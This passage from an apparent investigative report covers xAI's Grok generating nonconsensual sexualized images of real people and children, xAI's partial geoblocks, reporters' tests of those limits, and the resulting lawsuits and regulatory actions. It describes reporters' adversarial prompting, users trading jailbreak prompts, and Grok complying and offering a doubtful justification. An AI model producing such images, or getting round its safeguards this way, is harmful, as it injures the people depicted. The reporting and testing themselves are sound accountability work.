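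The first limit applied worldwide, but only to Grok's account. On the private routes, X promised a block only where the law required one, and it did not name those places. The table shows what each step covered, based on the companies' statements and reporters' findings about the edit button.

| Route | January 8–9 | January 14 | By March 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies from Grok's account | Subscribers only; xAI says it also blocked sexualized edits of real people | Edits of real people into revealing clothing blocked worldwide | No new limit announced |
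| Edit button on X | Open to everyone | Announced as subscribers only, but free users could still use it on January 15 | No new limit announced |
| Private Grok tab in X | Open | Images of real people in revealing clothing blocked where illegal | No new limit announced |
| Grok app and website | Open to everyone | Same block promised where illegal | Grok Imagine for subscribers only; fewer free images in ordinary chats |

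Once engineers can recognize and block a request to digitally undress a stranger, extending the block from one country to another mostly means changing a list. So where the private routes stayed open, the reason was xAI's policy, not a technical limit. Many internet companies follow local law country by country, and they reasonably fear letting the strictest government set the rules for everyone, but no government had asked xAI to let people undress strangers.

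xAI later gave the Canadian office a broader account, saying that from January 14 it had applied its blocks to the private tab, the app and the website for all users. That goes further than X's announcement, and reporters who tried those routes over the next two weeks got very different results.

### The blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Three governments blocked Grok instead of waiting for xAI's filters. Indonesia was the first, on January 10, followed by Malaysia on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. A national block is cruder than a filter because it also stops harmless uses, such as homework, but it doesn't depend on software recognizing each abusive request.

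The blocks were short. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI committed to removing specific tools that had raised child safety concerns. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X said it had added safety measures, and Indonesia did so on February 1. The commitment to the Philippines was potentially the strongest, because once a tool is removed, users can't get around its limits by changing their prompts.

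It is hard to tell how much these blocks influenced xAI. X announced its limits four days after Indonesia acted, but also two days after Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation and the same day California opened one. British ministers had also raised the possibility of banning X. All this pressure came within a week, whereas eleven days of complaints and an internal crisis protocol had produced no technical limits.

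### What reporters found in January

Siddiqui and colleagues found that after the announcement, US users could still use the Grok app to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. This did not necessarily break X's promise, which was to block such pictures in the app only in places where they are illegal.

Nine Reuters reporters ran a larger test, described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the six men and three women, based in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented.

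Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. One reporter said that a shy male colleague had been abused as a child, and Grok kept making images even after the reporter said the colleague had seen the pictures and was crying.

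The reporters tried again on January 27 and 28, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67 percent. That may be an improvement, but with so few prompts, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing. Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce the image 24 times but called the request inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave an error message, did not answer, or drew somebody else.

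The reporters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama the same or nearly the same prompts, and all three declined every time. This is the best evidence that xAI could have had a much stronger guardrail, since three competitors already had one. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the test doesn't show how well Grok blocked those. They also found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the flood of early January, so xAI had done most to fix the route that everyone could see.

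CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) describes a smaller, more direct test of the geoblock. On January 26, with a reporter's consent, colleagues asked Grok to put the reporter in a transparent bikini. Grok did so in the free app and in the tool for verified X users, on a device in Britain and with the location set to Belgium and the United States. British law covers transparent clothing, so one would expect a block there. The reporter's consent made this picture harmless, but according to Grok's own reply, it could not confirm consent.

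According to its reply to CBS News, Grok treated the edit as fiction because it could not identify the person. That may not be the real reason it complied, but the answer still points to a serious weakness in Musk's rule about imaginary adults. An image tool can't identify most women, so if it treats everyone it can't identify as imaginary, the rule protects only celebrities. Men were also at risk. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) called the safeguards "flimsy" and noted that they stopped only some of the more obvious requests.

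CBS News's tests and Reuters' second round of tests took place after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access to Grok. The reporters were in other countries, so their results did not show that xAI had broken its promises in either place. But the results did give anyone relying on xAI's assurances good reason to test them first.

### The March limit and later checks

By March 19, xAI had closed Grok Imagine to nonsubscribers in the app and on the website. It told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had also limited how many images free users could make in ordinary chats, so they could still make some. xAI could have done this on January 9, when it was already checking subscriptions on X, but it left the most private tools free for another two months.

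The paywall also made Grok harder for outsiders to check. Subscribers' private pictures were already hard to study. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection group, told NBC News that its analysts could not search for criminal material behind the paywall and no longer knew what users were making.

In April, NBC News reported finding dozens of sexualized AI images and videos of real women that Grok or its users had posted on X over the previous month. Many showed pop stars or actresses. None of the women were naked and none appeared to be minors, and Grok turned down or ignored many of the requests that NBC News saw. The number of such pictures seemed to have fallen sharply since January. Most of the examples disappeared from X after NBC News shared its findings with xAI. The reporters had found them using X's ordinary search, which xAI could have done first.

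X told the Canadian office in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The office replied that it did not know what baseline X was using. If the baseline was January's average of 11,400 sexualized images an hour, 5,700 an hour would remain. Outside evidence suggests that public images fell by much more than half, so X was probably counting something else, such as posts its moderators classed as violations. xAI gave no figures for the app or website. In June, the office concluded that the companies had not demonstrated that their safeguards worked. It had recommended suspending Grok Imagine until they did. The companies declined, but agreed to yearly outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics.

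In June, WIRED also found photorealistic, explicit pictures of famous women on Grok's public pages, and IBTimes UK reported that xAI then removed the links. The pictures may date from before the restrictions, so they are stronger evidence that xAI hadn't removed old pictures than that Grok would still make new ones. In April, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh told NBC News that Grok "was and still is unmistakably" the world's largest generator of nonconsensual synthetic nudity. She may be right, but her research was still under way and she gave no new count.

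There seems to have been much less testing in the second half of the year. The clearest evidence from that period is the sexualized image of herself that Julie Menin, the city council speaker, described at the New York hearing in October. One picture can't show how often Grok complies, but Menin is an identifiable person, and xAI had said that it was blocking such images from January. Nobody appears to have repeated Reuters' test with the same prompts, which would be an easy way to find out whether the 67 percent has fallen.

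### Did xAI act promptly?

Critics said in January that X was making money from abuse by charging for the image tool. Virginia's lawsuit, which also calls X's January statements deceptive, says the paywall "simply made that generation profitable," AsiaOne reported. The company responded to both state lawsuits on November 23 in a statement that Silverman (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. It said it had "acted promptly" to strengthen Grok Imagine's safeguards after people abused the tool "earlier this year," and that it keeps testing and adjusting them. It also said classifiers screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and every output afterward.

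The charge about profit is only partly fair. For at least some days, X was selling access to a tool that people were using to undress strangers in images, and its first public remedy was to require payment. But nobody has shown how many people subscribed for that purpose. Within a week, X also announced that subscribers could not use Grok's account for such edits, and a company that mainly wanted to sell those edits would not have done that.

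The claim that xAI keeps adjusting its protections is credible. Grok's public replies changed greatly after January, and xAI told the Canadian office that it had improved its detection of minors and requests to remove clothing. It was also testing a system that would consider a request's context. Dupré (2026) noted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that xAI had sued a Grok user in July. The tone had also changed. In January and February, reporters who asked about the images often received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies."

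The word "promptly" is much harder to accept. People had been using Grok to undress women since May 2025, so the misuse did not begin "earlier this year." Even counting from December 28, xAI took 11 days to introduce a technical limit and 17 to announce a block on bikini edits. A month after December 28, Grok was still complying with two-thirds of Reuters' prompts. X nonetheless wrote in a privacy assessment updated in March that the episode "evidences the effectiveness" of its response protocol, but the Canadian office disagreed.

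At a Dutch court hearing in March, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools. No company can, but xAI had also underestimated the abuse. Before the scandal, according to the Canadian office, it rated the risk that Grok would periodically generate sexualized deepfakes as "low" because of its existing safeguards. It did not separately assess Grok's public account because it saw the account as only another way to reach existing services. The office found that if xAI had built strong safeguards before the launch, it could probably have prevented such images at a comparable cost while still offering an image editor.

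## Can a company be held liable for choosing weak safeguards?

Few laws directly require an AI company to have strong guardrails, so the governments and victims suing xAI have mostly relied on older laws. Virginia and Oregon accuse the company of misleading consumers, while several victims argue that Grok is a defective product. European regulators have looked into whether X assessed the risks of Grok's image tools before releasing them. If xAI weakened its guardrails to gain users, that would matter a lot in some of these cases but very little in others.

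| Legal theory | What the other side must show | Importance of a choice made for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive trade practice | The company misled consumers about its safeguards | Low for liability, higher for penalties that require willfulness |
| Unfair trade practice | The product caused harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid | Moderate |
| Strict liability for defective design | An unsafe design caused an injury | Low, except for punitive damages |
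| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care | Moderate, as evidence that it knew the risk |
| Knowing production or possession of CSAM | The company knew what it was making or storing | High, but not enough alone |
| Duty to assess risk | The company did not properly assess or reduce a risk | Low for the breach, higher for the size of a fine |

A jury in a design-defect case could find xAI liable even if everyone at the company had tried to make Grok safe. In a deception case, xAI could win even if it had chosen weak guardrails purely for growth, as long as it had never led anyone to think they were strong.

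### Misleading consumers

Growth is central to the suit that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, filed on November 23, 2026. He alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" on tens of millions of new users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). But he is suing under a consumer protection law, mainly for misrepresenting those safeguards. A summary in his office's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) refers to millions of Virginians misled by "false reassurances that their data and images would be safe."

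Jones's main example is X's announcement in January that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. He says users could still make such pictures in the separate app and on the website. He also says users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which get around a model's limits, and that the companies were slow to respond.

The first point is weaker than it sounds because X promised a worldwide block only for Grok's own account. In the app, it promised to block the pictures only where they were illegal. xAI can therefore argue that the announcement was accurate. Jones can reply that most readers would not have noticed the difference, and that a statement can mislead people even if it is literally true.

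xAI's marketing causes problems for both sides. A company that advertised a spicy mode can hardly claim that it presented Grok as tightly controlled, but a customer who saw the advertising would also have trouble claiming to have expected that. The deception claim is easier to make for someone who only used X to post photographs and had never looked at Grok's settings.

Baltimore, which sued on March 24, relies more on the companies' written rules. X advertised "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" and allowed adult nudity only if the people shown had consented. The city argues that these rules were promises to consumers and that Grok, the companies' own product, broke them. This is a much better argument than the city's claim that the companies implied Grok had safeguards against abusive images by calling it "truth seeking," a phrase that has nothing to do with images.

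Baltimore also accuses the companies of unfair practices, a claim that does not require a false statement. A woman whose photograph is on X cannot protect herself by avoiding Grok, because a stranger can use it to alter her picture. Under the usual American test for unfairness, a court weighs such harm against any benefit to consumers or competition. More users for xAI would not count as a benefit to consumers, although a free and useful image editor might.

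The city estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 of its residents have X accounts. It got this number by applying the national rate to its population, so it does not know how many residents saw Grok's pictures or appeared in them.

### Evidence and penalties in the state suits

Rankin wrote that Virginia's and Oregon's lawsuits both draw heavily on news reports. That is normal at this stage, because plaintiffs can sue before they have the other side's documents. If the cases survive the companies' first objections, the states can demand internal messages and logs and question employees under oath. They could then find out which managers received the warnings that former staff described to The Washington Post. Devin Kim's suit might also bring out some internal documents, though it concerns his firing.

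Relying on the press has already led to mistakes in other suits. Baltimore at one point says the 3 million sexualized images appeared in the eleven days after Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate's count started two days before his post. Lawyers for the Tennessee teenagers say the center sampled 200,000 images, ten times the real number. Neither error changes the argument much, but xAI's lawyers will point them out.

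Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, a court order against further violations, and the surrender of any "ill-gotten gains." Oregon's requests are similar, and *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that the state wants the company to give up its profits from the tool. The total in Virginia depends mostly on what counts as a violation, which the state would have to prove at trial. The maximum would be $2.5 billion, several times SpaceX's legal reserve, if a court counted one violation for each of a million accounts, but only $25,000 if it counted ten misleading statements.

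Whether xAI acted deliberately matters most for these penalties, because Virginia's apply only to willful violations. Both states can cite a letter that they and other jurisdictions sent xAI on January 23, ten months before they sued. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026), 35 attorneys general told the company that Grok's ability to make nonconsensual images appeared to be "a feature, not a bug." The Oregon Department of Justice used the same phrase in November.

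In the letter, the attorneys general demanded to know how xAI would stop Grok from making nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, remove what it had already made, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content. xAI can't easily claim it didn't know about the problem once it had received the letter. But the letter came after the January surge, so it doesn't show what the company knew when it released the edit button.

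Both attorneys general who sued are Democrats, but the coalition behind the letter was bipartisan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation in January. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) still described California's case as an investigation after the company changed its name in July.

### Is Grok a defective product?

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15. She said Grok had altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked or in sexual situations. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported that she had asked publicly and privately for the pictures to come down. The Verge wrote that she called Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed" and a public nuisance, a term for conduct that harms the community.

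The three Tennessee teenagers sued in California two months later. Their complaint, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), contains 13 claims, including defective design, negligence and public nuisance. The first plaintiff learned of the images around December 6, 2025, when an anonymous Instagram user told her that someone she knew had shared sexual pictures of her and other girls on Discord, a chat service. She recognized her school yearbook photo and one from her Homecoming dance among the original photos used to make them.

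A defective design claim can rest on strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, the plaintiffs have to show that the design was unsafe and caused their injuries, whatever the company intended. Under negligence, they have to show that a reasonable company would have been more careful. In both, it helps to show that a safer design was available. The teenagers' lawyers list training filters, input and output filters, and testing by outside experts. Reuters' January test, in which three rival chatbots declined every prompt, is better evidence that a safer design was available.

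American judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs $5 million a year and would prevent 100,000 abusive pictures, each causing an average of $500 in harm. The expected loss without it is $50 million, so a reasonable company would install it. These figures are invented, and no one can reliably put a price on humiliation, but the filter would still be worthwhile if the harm were only a fifth as large.

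Growth could help or hurt xAI in this calculation. xAI could argue that the burden of a strict filter includes wrongly rejecting harmless requests and annoying customers. That argument has some merit, because a company doesn't have to ruin a useful product to prevent every misuse. Revenue from people who wanted to digitally undress strangers is a much worse reason to leave out a filter. The Canadian privacy commissioner also found that xAI could have built strong safeguards at a comparable cost, which suggests that B was small.

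A deliberate choice matters more when a jury considers punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. In California, a plaintiff generally has to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been responsible for the conduct or approved it. So it would matter legally whether a junior engineer forgot a filter or a senior executive decided against one. The teenagers' lawyers quote an August 2025 post in which Musk defended spicy mode by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax videotapes. They interpret the post as a reference to the pornography available on VHS, and therefore as evidence of a business decision.

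The design claims have several weaknesses. Courts have disagreed over whether software counts as a product. Product liability also developed mainly for physical injuries, whereas most of Grok's victims suffered distress and humiliation. In every case, a user asked for the picture or chose a sexual setting. The teenagers' lawyers reply that such a user was using Grok as intended, since xAI advertised it for "spicy" content. That reply is reasonably strong for pictures of adults but weaker for pictures of children, because xAI's rules always prohibited sexual images of them.

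Another difficulty in the Tennessee case is linking the pictures to xAI. The lawyers say the perpetrator reached Grok through another company's app and that xAI's servers made the pictures, but they plead this "on information and belief," meaning they believe it but do not yet claim direct proof. They name several apps built on Grok Imagine, but their source is an xAI announcement from January 28, 2026, more than seven weeks after the first plaintiff learned of the pictures of her. xAI may have had similar arrangements earlier, and its server records could show whether it did. If the lawyers are right, the limits xAI placed on X in January would not necessarily have protected these girls.

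More plaintiffs have since joined the teenagers' case and allege that Grok made CSAM of them too, according to *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) by Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing the teenagers. A separate class action, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), began in the same court on January 23 and is mostly about images of adults. Bloomberg Government reported that the lawyers in that case say xAI knew of the danger and chose to "capitalize" on the demand for humiliating images. The survivor who sued in August over Grok's training data makes a related accusation.

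### When knowledge matters

Some of the teenagers' claims depend on what xAI knew. US law lets victims sue those who knowingly produce, distribute or possess CSAM, including pictures altered to show an identifiable child. For possession alone, the teenagers' lawyers ask for at least $150,000 per violation from each of the two xAI companies they are suing. They classify three pictures and one video of the first plaintiff as CSAM. If each file counted as a violation, she could claim $600,000 from each company for possession.

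They argue that xAI's leaders knew a model able to make sexual images of adults could also make them of children, and released it anyway. It is plausible that the leaders knew this, but that is knowledge of a general risk. xAI can answer that nobody there knew about these particular files, which software had produced automatically. A court would have to decide whether knowing that a system will sometimes make illegal pictures amounts to knowing that it has made one. The growth motive would help explain why xAI took the risk, but it would not show that xAI knowingly made CSAM.

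Prosecutors in Paris searched X's offices in February 2026 as part of a criminal investigation into suspected offenses, including complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes. They summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to interviews in April. To convict someone of complicity, prosecutors generally have to show that the person knowingly helped, so evidence of who approved the image tools would matter more than in a case about defective design.

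### Privacy and the use of someone's likeness

Under privacy law, a victim can also challenge what a company did with her photograph without proving that its product was defective. In Britain, people can sue over the misuse of private information or personal data. Such claims depend less on xAI's motives and are available to claimants such as Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament who has taken legal action over Grok's images.

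American privacy law is more fragmented. The teenagers rely partly on a California law against using someone's likeness for advertising or sales without permission. Under it, they can recover $750 or their actual damages, whichever is greater, plus profits from the use. This is one of their weaker claims, because xAI made money from a tool that could edit anyone's picture, which differs from using a particular girl's face to sell subscriptions.

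In June, Canada's privacy commissioner reached a much clearer finding against X and xAI, one that did not depend on proof that they wanted the abuse. But the commissioner has no legal power to fine companies, which may help explain why X and xAI felt able to refuse to suspend Grok Imagine. They instead accepted audits and reports, which are a form of supervision rather than punishment.

### Duties to assess risk before release

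Regulators in the EU and Britain can act before anyone proves that a particular person suffered harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks from their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also assess these risks before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on them. The European Commission opened its investigation in January into whether X had done this before adding Grok's features.

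This theory fits the history of Grok's image tools unusually well, since xAI rated the risk of sexualized deepfakes as "low" before the scandal. A regulator would not need to show that Musk wanted engagement or that anyone ignored a warning, because even an honest assessment can break the law if it is careless.

Motive could still affect a fine. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for either a negligent or an intentional breach. On 2025 figures, the maximum would be about $192 million for X and xAI together, or $1.1 billion if the Commission counted all of SpaceX.

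Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a similar investigation on January 12. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and update that assessment before making a significant change to their service. Adding a button that lets anyone edit a stranger's photograph probably counts as a significant change. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

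Both investigations concern X, and neither directly covers the separate Grok app, where users made some of the most explicit pictures. Laws written for social networks apply less clearly to a private conversation with a chatbot, even if the same model produces the same picture.

### Can xAI blame its users?

xAI's main public defense is that people who make these images break its rules and are the real wrongdoers. It has filed at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of creating CSAM or nonconsensual sexual images, according to AsiaOne. The suits may deter some people, and there is nothing inconsistent about holding both the user and the company responsible. A user who asked for an illegal picture did something wrong even if xAI should have blocked the request.

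But blaming users is at best a partial defense. It is strongest against the negligence and design claims, where xAI can argue that somebody else caused the injury. Courts often hold a company responsible for misuse it could easily have foreseen, though, and X's users had been publicly misusing Grok this way since May 2025. The defense does little to answer the charge that X failed to assess the risk, since such an assessment is meant to anticipate what users will do. Nor does it answer the claim that the companies misled people about their safeguards.

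xAI has used its terms against victims as well. It sued St. Clair in Texas on the day she sued in New York, saying she had broken an agreement to bring disputes there. She called this "jurisdictional bullying," according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). In August, xAI asked the Texas court to keep its case alive, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported.

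St. Clair has lost at least two early rulings, but neither decided whether Grok was defective. In January, a federal judge in New York denied her request for an immediate order against xAI, though he told the company to explain why she should not get one, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reported that in July the court refused to delay moving her case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene.

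xAI's suit against her is before Judge Reed O'Connor, who has presided over two other Musk-related cases and whose 2023 financial disclosure listed Tesla stock, KQED wrote. X's terms have sent users to that part of Texas since November 2024, although the company has its headquarters in a different judicial district. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called this "a form of judge shopping." X did not tell KQED why it had chosen those courts.

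xAI has had less success enforcing its terms in California. In the class action that began on January 23, xAI argued that three of the four plaintiffs had each twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about its terms and kept using X. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not produced screenshots of the sign-up screens, and that one man had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later versions. The judge declined to move the case to Texas or to pause it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He also let the plaintiffs remain anonymous.

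In an unrelated privacy case on August 13, another San José judge found that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen did not display the terms conspicuously enough to form a contract, according to PPC Land (2026). That ruling does not settle the question for X users, who saw different screens. According to xAI, three judges in the same district had already enforced X's Texas clause.

A company can hold its customers to its terms, but this approach doesn't cover the many people harmed by an image tool who never became customers. The fourth plaintiff in the class action apparently didn't use X at all. She learned in February that police had arrested her father on charges involving CSAM, and she says he had used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child.

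### Does Section 230 cover pictures that Grok makes?

Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. If a user makes a fake nude with another company's software and uploads it to X, the law usually protects X from a claim that treats X as the publisher. The law does not protect a company from liability for content that the company created, even partly.

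When a user uploads a photograph and asks Grok to show the person in a bikini, the user supplies the face and the idea, but xAI's model draws the body and the clothing. xAI could argue that Grok is a neutral tool that does what people ask, much like a photo editor. St. Clair's lawyers say that whatever Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation." The teenagers' lawyers add that an image model typically starts with visual noise and refines it in many steps, none of which the user controls.

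Immunity is probably hardest to defend when Grok added something nobody had requested, as in The Verge's test of spicy mode. It is also hard to defend when Grok's own account posted the picture, because xAI's software made it and the company's account published it. xAI would have its best case if the model exactly followed a user's detailed written request. Even then, the user would have supplied only a description, and xAI's software would have made the picture.

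Motive has little bearing on this question. A company is still the maker of a picture it produced by accident, and a company that hosts other people's pictures can be immune even if it does so purely for profit. No American court appears to have ruled on the issue in a case about Grok's images.

Litigation against Meta suggests a way around the problem. According to the Daily Journal, the judge has allowed claims about decisions Meta itself actively implemented, but plans to remind jurors daily that the company is not liable for what third parties post. By the same logic, victims could challenge X's decision to put an edit button on every photograph, or to offer no way to opt out. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* uses St. Clair's case to discuss this kind of liability for deepfakes.

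Section 230 also helps explain how lawyers have framed the other suits. Virginia and Oregon focus on what the companies said about their own safeguards, and those statements did not come from users. The teenagers accuse xAI of benefiting from sex trafficking, and Congress made an exception to Section 230 for certain trafficking claims. Section 230 does not protect xAI in Europe or Canada.

### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law

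Minnesota passed a law against the technology itself. The state can fine companies $500,000 per violation if they enable users to create AI-generated nude images of real people, and it does not have to show that the company misled anyone. One violation could cost as much as 200 willful violations in Virginia.

xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the law infringed free speech. It requested an emergency order on July 29, three days before the law took effect. The court refused, and in the *xAI TRO Order* (2026) it pointed out that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. A delay like that, the court reasoned, suggested that the harm was not immediate.

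In early September, Judge Donovan Frank also refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He wrote that the state had acted to protect people from the "undisputed harm" of nudification technology, but he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI said it would appeal. The state's request to dismiss the case was pending.

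xAI's free speech argument is serious, even though the company is an unsympathetic plaintiff. Pictures are generally a form of expression, and a law that restricts them because of their content usually has to be narrow. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though critical of the company, argued that Minnesota's law was not narrow enough. A ban that covered a medical illustration, or an adult's edit of her own photo, would be harder to defend than one limited to nonconsensual images. The case for a constitutional right to supply fake nudes of people who have not agreed to them is much weaker.

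xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared the fines. This suggests that a large penalty for each violation can change what a company offers before any court finds it liable. It also fits the history of Grok's geoblocks, which xAI was most willing to promise where the law clearly prohibited the pictures.

### What the newer laws change

Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Someone like Maddie, the student whose reports to X got no response, can now cite the act, but only if the image shows nudity or sexual conduct. An ordinary bikini edit would probably not qualify.

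The removal duty applies only after a picture is published and someone finds and reports it. At its average rate in early January, Grok would post almost 550,000 sexualized images in the 48 hours that X has to remove one. The act can limit how long a picture stays up, but it does little to make a company build better safeguards. It also has no effect on a picture that stays in a private app.

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited AI "nudification" apps and AI systems that generate CSAM, under an amendment that took effect in July. With a ban of this kind, authorities can act before a victim reports an image, and they need much less evidence of why a company chose weak safeguards.

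## Did Musk himself decide this, and was engagement the reason?

Siddiqui and colleagues claimed that xAI loosened Grok's guardrails, that Musk directed this, that he did it to gain users, and that he knew the risks. Any of these could be true without the next. For example, xAI could have loosened the guardrails without Musk's involvement, or he could have directed the change for reasons other than gaining users.

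### How good are the Post's sources?

The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and several people familiar with Musk's thinking, but far fewer people supported any single detail.

| Detail | Support given in the article | Link to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| The waiver on sexual content | A copy, confirmed by two former employees | None |
| The companions' instructions | Code from Grok's website, which the Post verified | None |
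| Musk's constant presence and push for popularity | Two people | Describes his conduct |
| His promotion of "user active seconds" | Two people | Describes his conduct |
| The advice to skip sexual material, later reversed | Three people on the advice, two on the reversal | No decision-maker named |
| Requests to undress people, mostly fulfilled | One person | None |
| Warnings from X's safety teams | Two people | Went to unnamed managers |
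| Musk's messages to xAI engineers | Ashley St. Clair, by name | Describes his instructions |

The documents are hard to dispute. The waiver shows that xAI expected its staff to work with sexual material, and the code shows that xAI designed its companions to keep people talking. But the published parts of the waiver and the code do not mention Musk.

The interviews are harder to weigh because Siddiqui and colleagues often credit a detail to "two of the people" without indicating whether they mean the same two each time. If the same two people described Musk's presence, the metric and the warnings, the article depends on fewer witnesses than its total suggests. Two people who agree are still decent evidence of what they saw, such as what Musk promoted in meetings, but weaker evidence of why he promoted it. The people familiar with his thinking might know his reasons, but the reporters do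 not credit any particular detail to them.

Some sources asked for anonymity because they feared professional retribution. Former employees can also have grudges, and readers can't check anonymous sources for those. Business Insider had found much the same thing about the training work months earlier, in its own interviews with more than 30 workers, but no comparable second set of interviews covers Musk's motives.

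Musk and both companies had a chance to dispute the details but did not reply, so nobody has offered a competing account of the meetings. Their silence is not an admission, since xAI was answering most reporters with an automatic insult at the time. In its November 2026 statement, as Rankin quotes it, the company blames users and does not discuss Musk's role.

The article reports no order from Musk to loosen the limits on sexual content. It describes his long hours, the metric and his annoyance at Grok's ranking, then says xAI embraced sexual material "as part of this push for relevance." That phrase links Musk's priorities to the company's decisions, and the reporters attribute it to their interviews and documents as a whole. They do not say who reversed the advice on labeling, who wrote Ani's instructions or who approved the edit button.

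Much of the evidence connecting Musk to the decision is a matter of timing. Human resources sent its note about explicit material soon after he returned to xAI, and Ani appeared weeks after his arrival. But xAI issued the waiver before he officially left government, and it was already working on avatars in April. These dates make his return to the office a poor explanation for everything that followed, but they don't rule out his involvement, because he controlled xAI throughout and could have given instructions from Washington.

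### Which guardrails did xAI loosen?

There is good evidence that xAI loosened its limits on sexual content. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* reported that Grok's image generator banned nudity when it launched in August 2024, although xAI had not published its exact rules. A year later, xAI was advertising a mode that could produce nudity, and it had told at least one worker that labeling AI-made nudes was fine.

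The limits were already loose before that. Fortune (2024) quoted Alejandra Caraballo, a civil rights lawyer at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, calling the new image generator "reckless" and "irresponsible" at a time when critics were mainly worried about political fakes. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 Grok also had an "Unhinged Mode," which xAI described as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive." Musk was still working in government then. The sexual products of that summer therefore extended xAI's existing approach.

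"Loosened" is less accurate for photographs of real people, because xAI seems never to have had a filter that reliably stopped bikini edits. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies "stripped out" standard safeguards, but no former employee has publicly described xAI removing such a filter. xAI restricted some requests after bad publicity in May 2025, then put the tool in front of far more people in December.

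Whether xAI removed a working filter or never built one matters for Musk's responsibility. Somebody has to decide to remove a filter, but a company can fail to build one simply because nobody senior insists on it.

### Did Musk direct it?

CNN's article from early January 2026 has the most specific account of Musk objecting to limits. A source with knowledge of xAI told CNN that Musk had "been unhappy about over-censoring" for a long time and had pushed back against guardrails. In the weeks before the scandal, the source said, he met staff from several teams and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine, the tool behind the undressing edits.

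This account comes from one anonymous person, who did not say which restrictions Musk meant. Musk may have been complaining that Grok Imagine refused sexual pictures, or that it refused violent scenes or harmless jokes. Gold also does not report what xAI did after the meeting. So the meeting is good evidence of Musk's attitude shortly before the edit button came out, but it does not show that he asked for anything that caused the January images.

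Two former employees spoke to The Verge for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* in February. One said that many release decisions were made in a company-wide group chat on X that included Musk. The other said Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model and regarded safety as a form of censorship. The second directly attributed an aim to Musk, which the Post's reporters did not do for sexual content. But "unhinged" could also refer to insults and swearing, as it did in the mode of that name.

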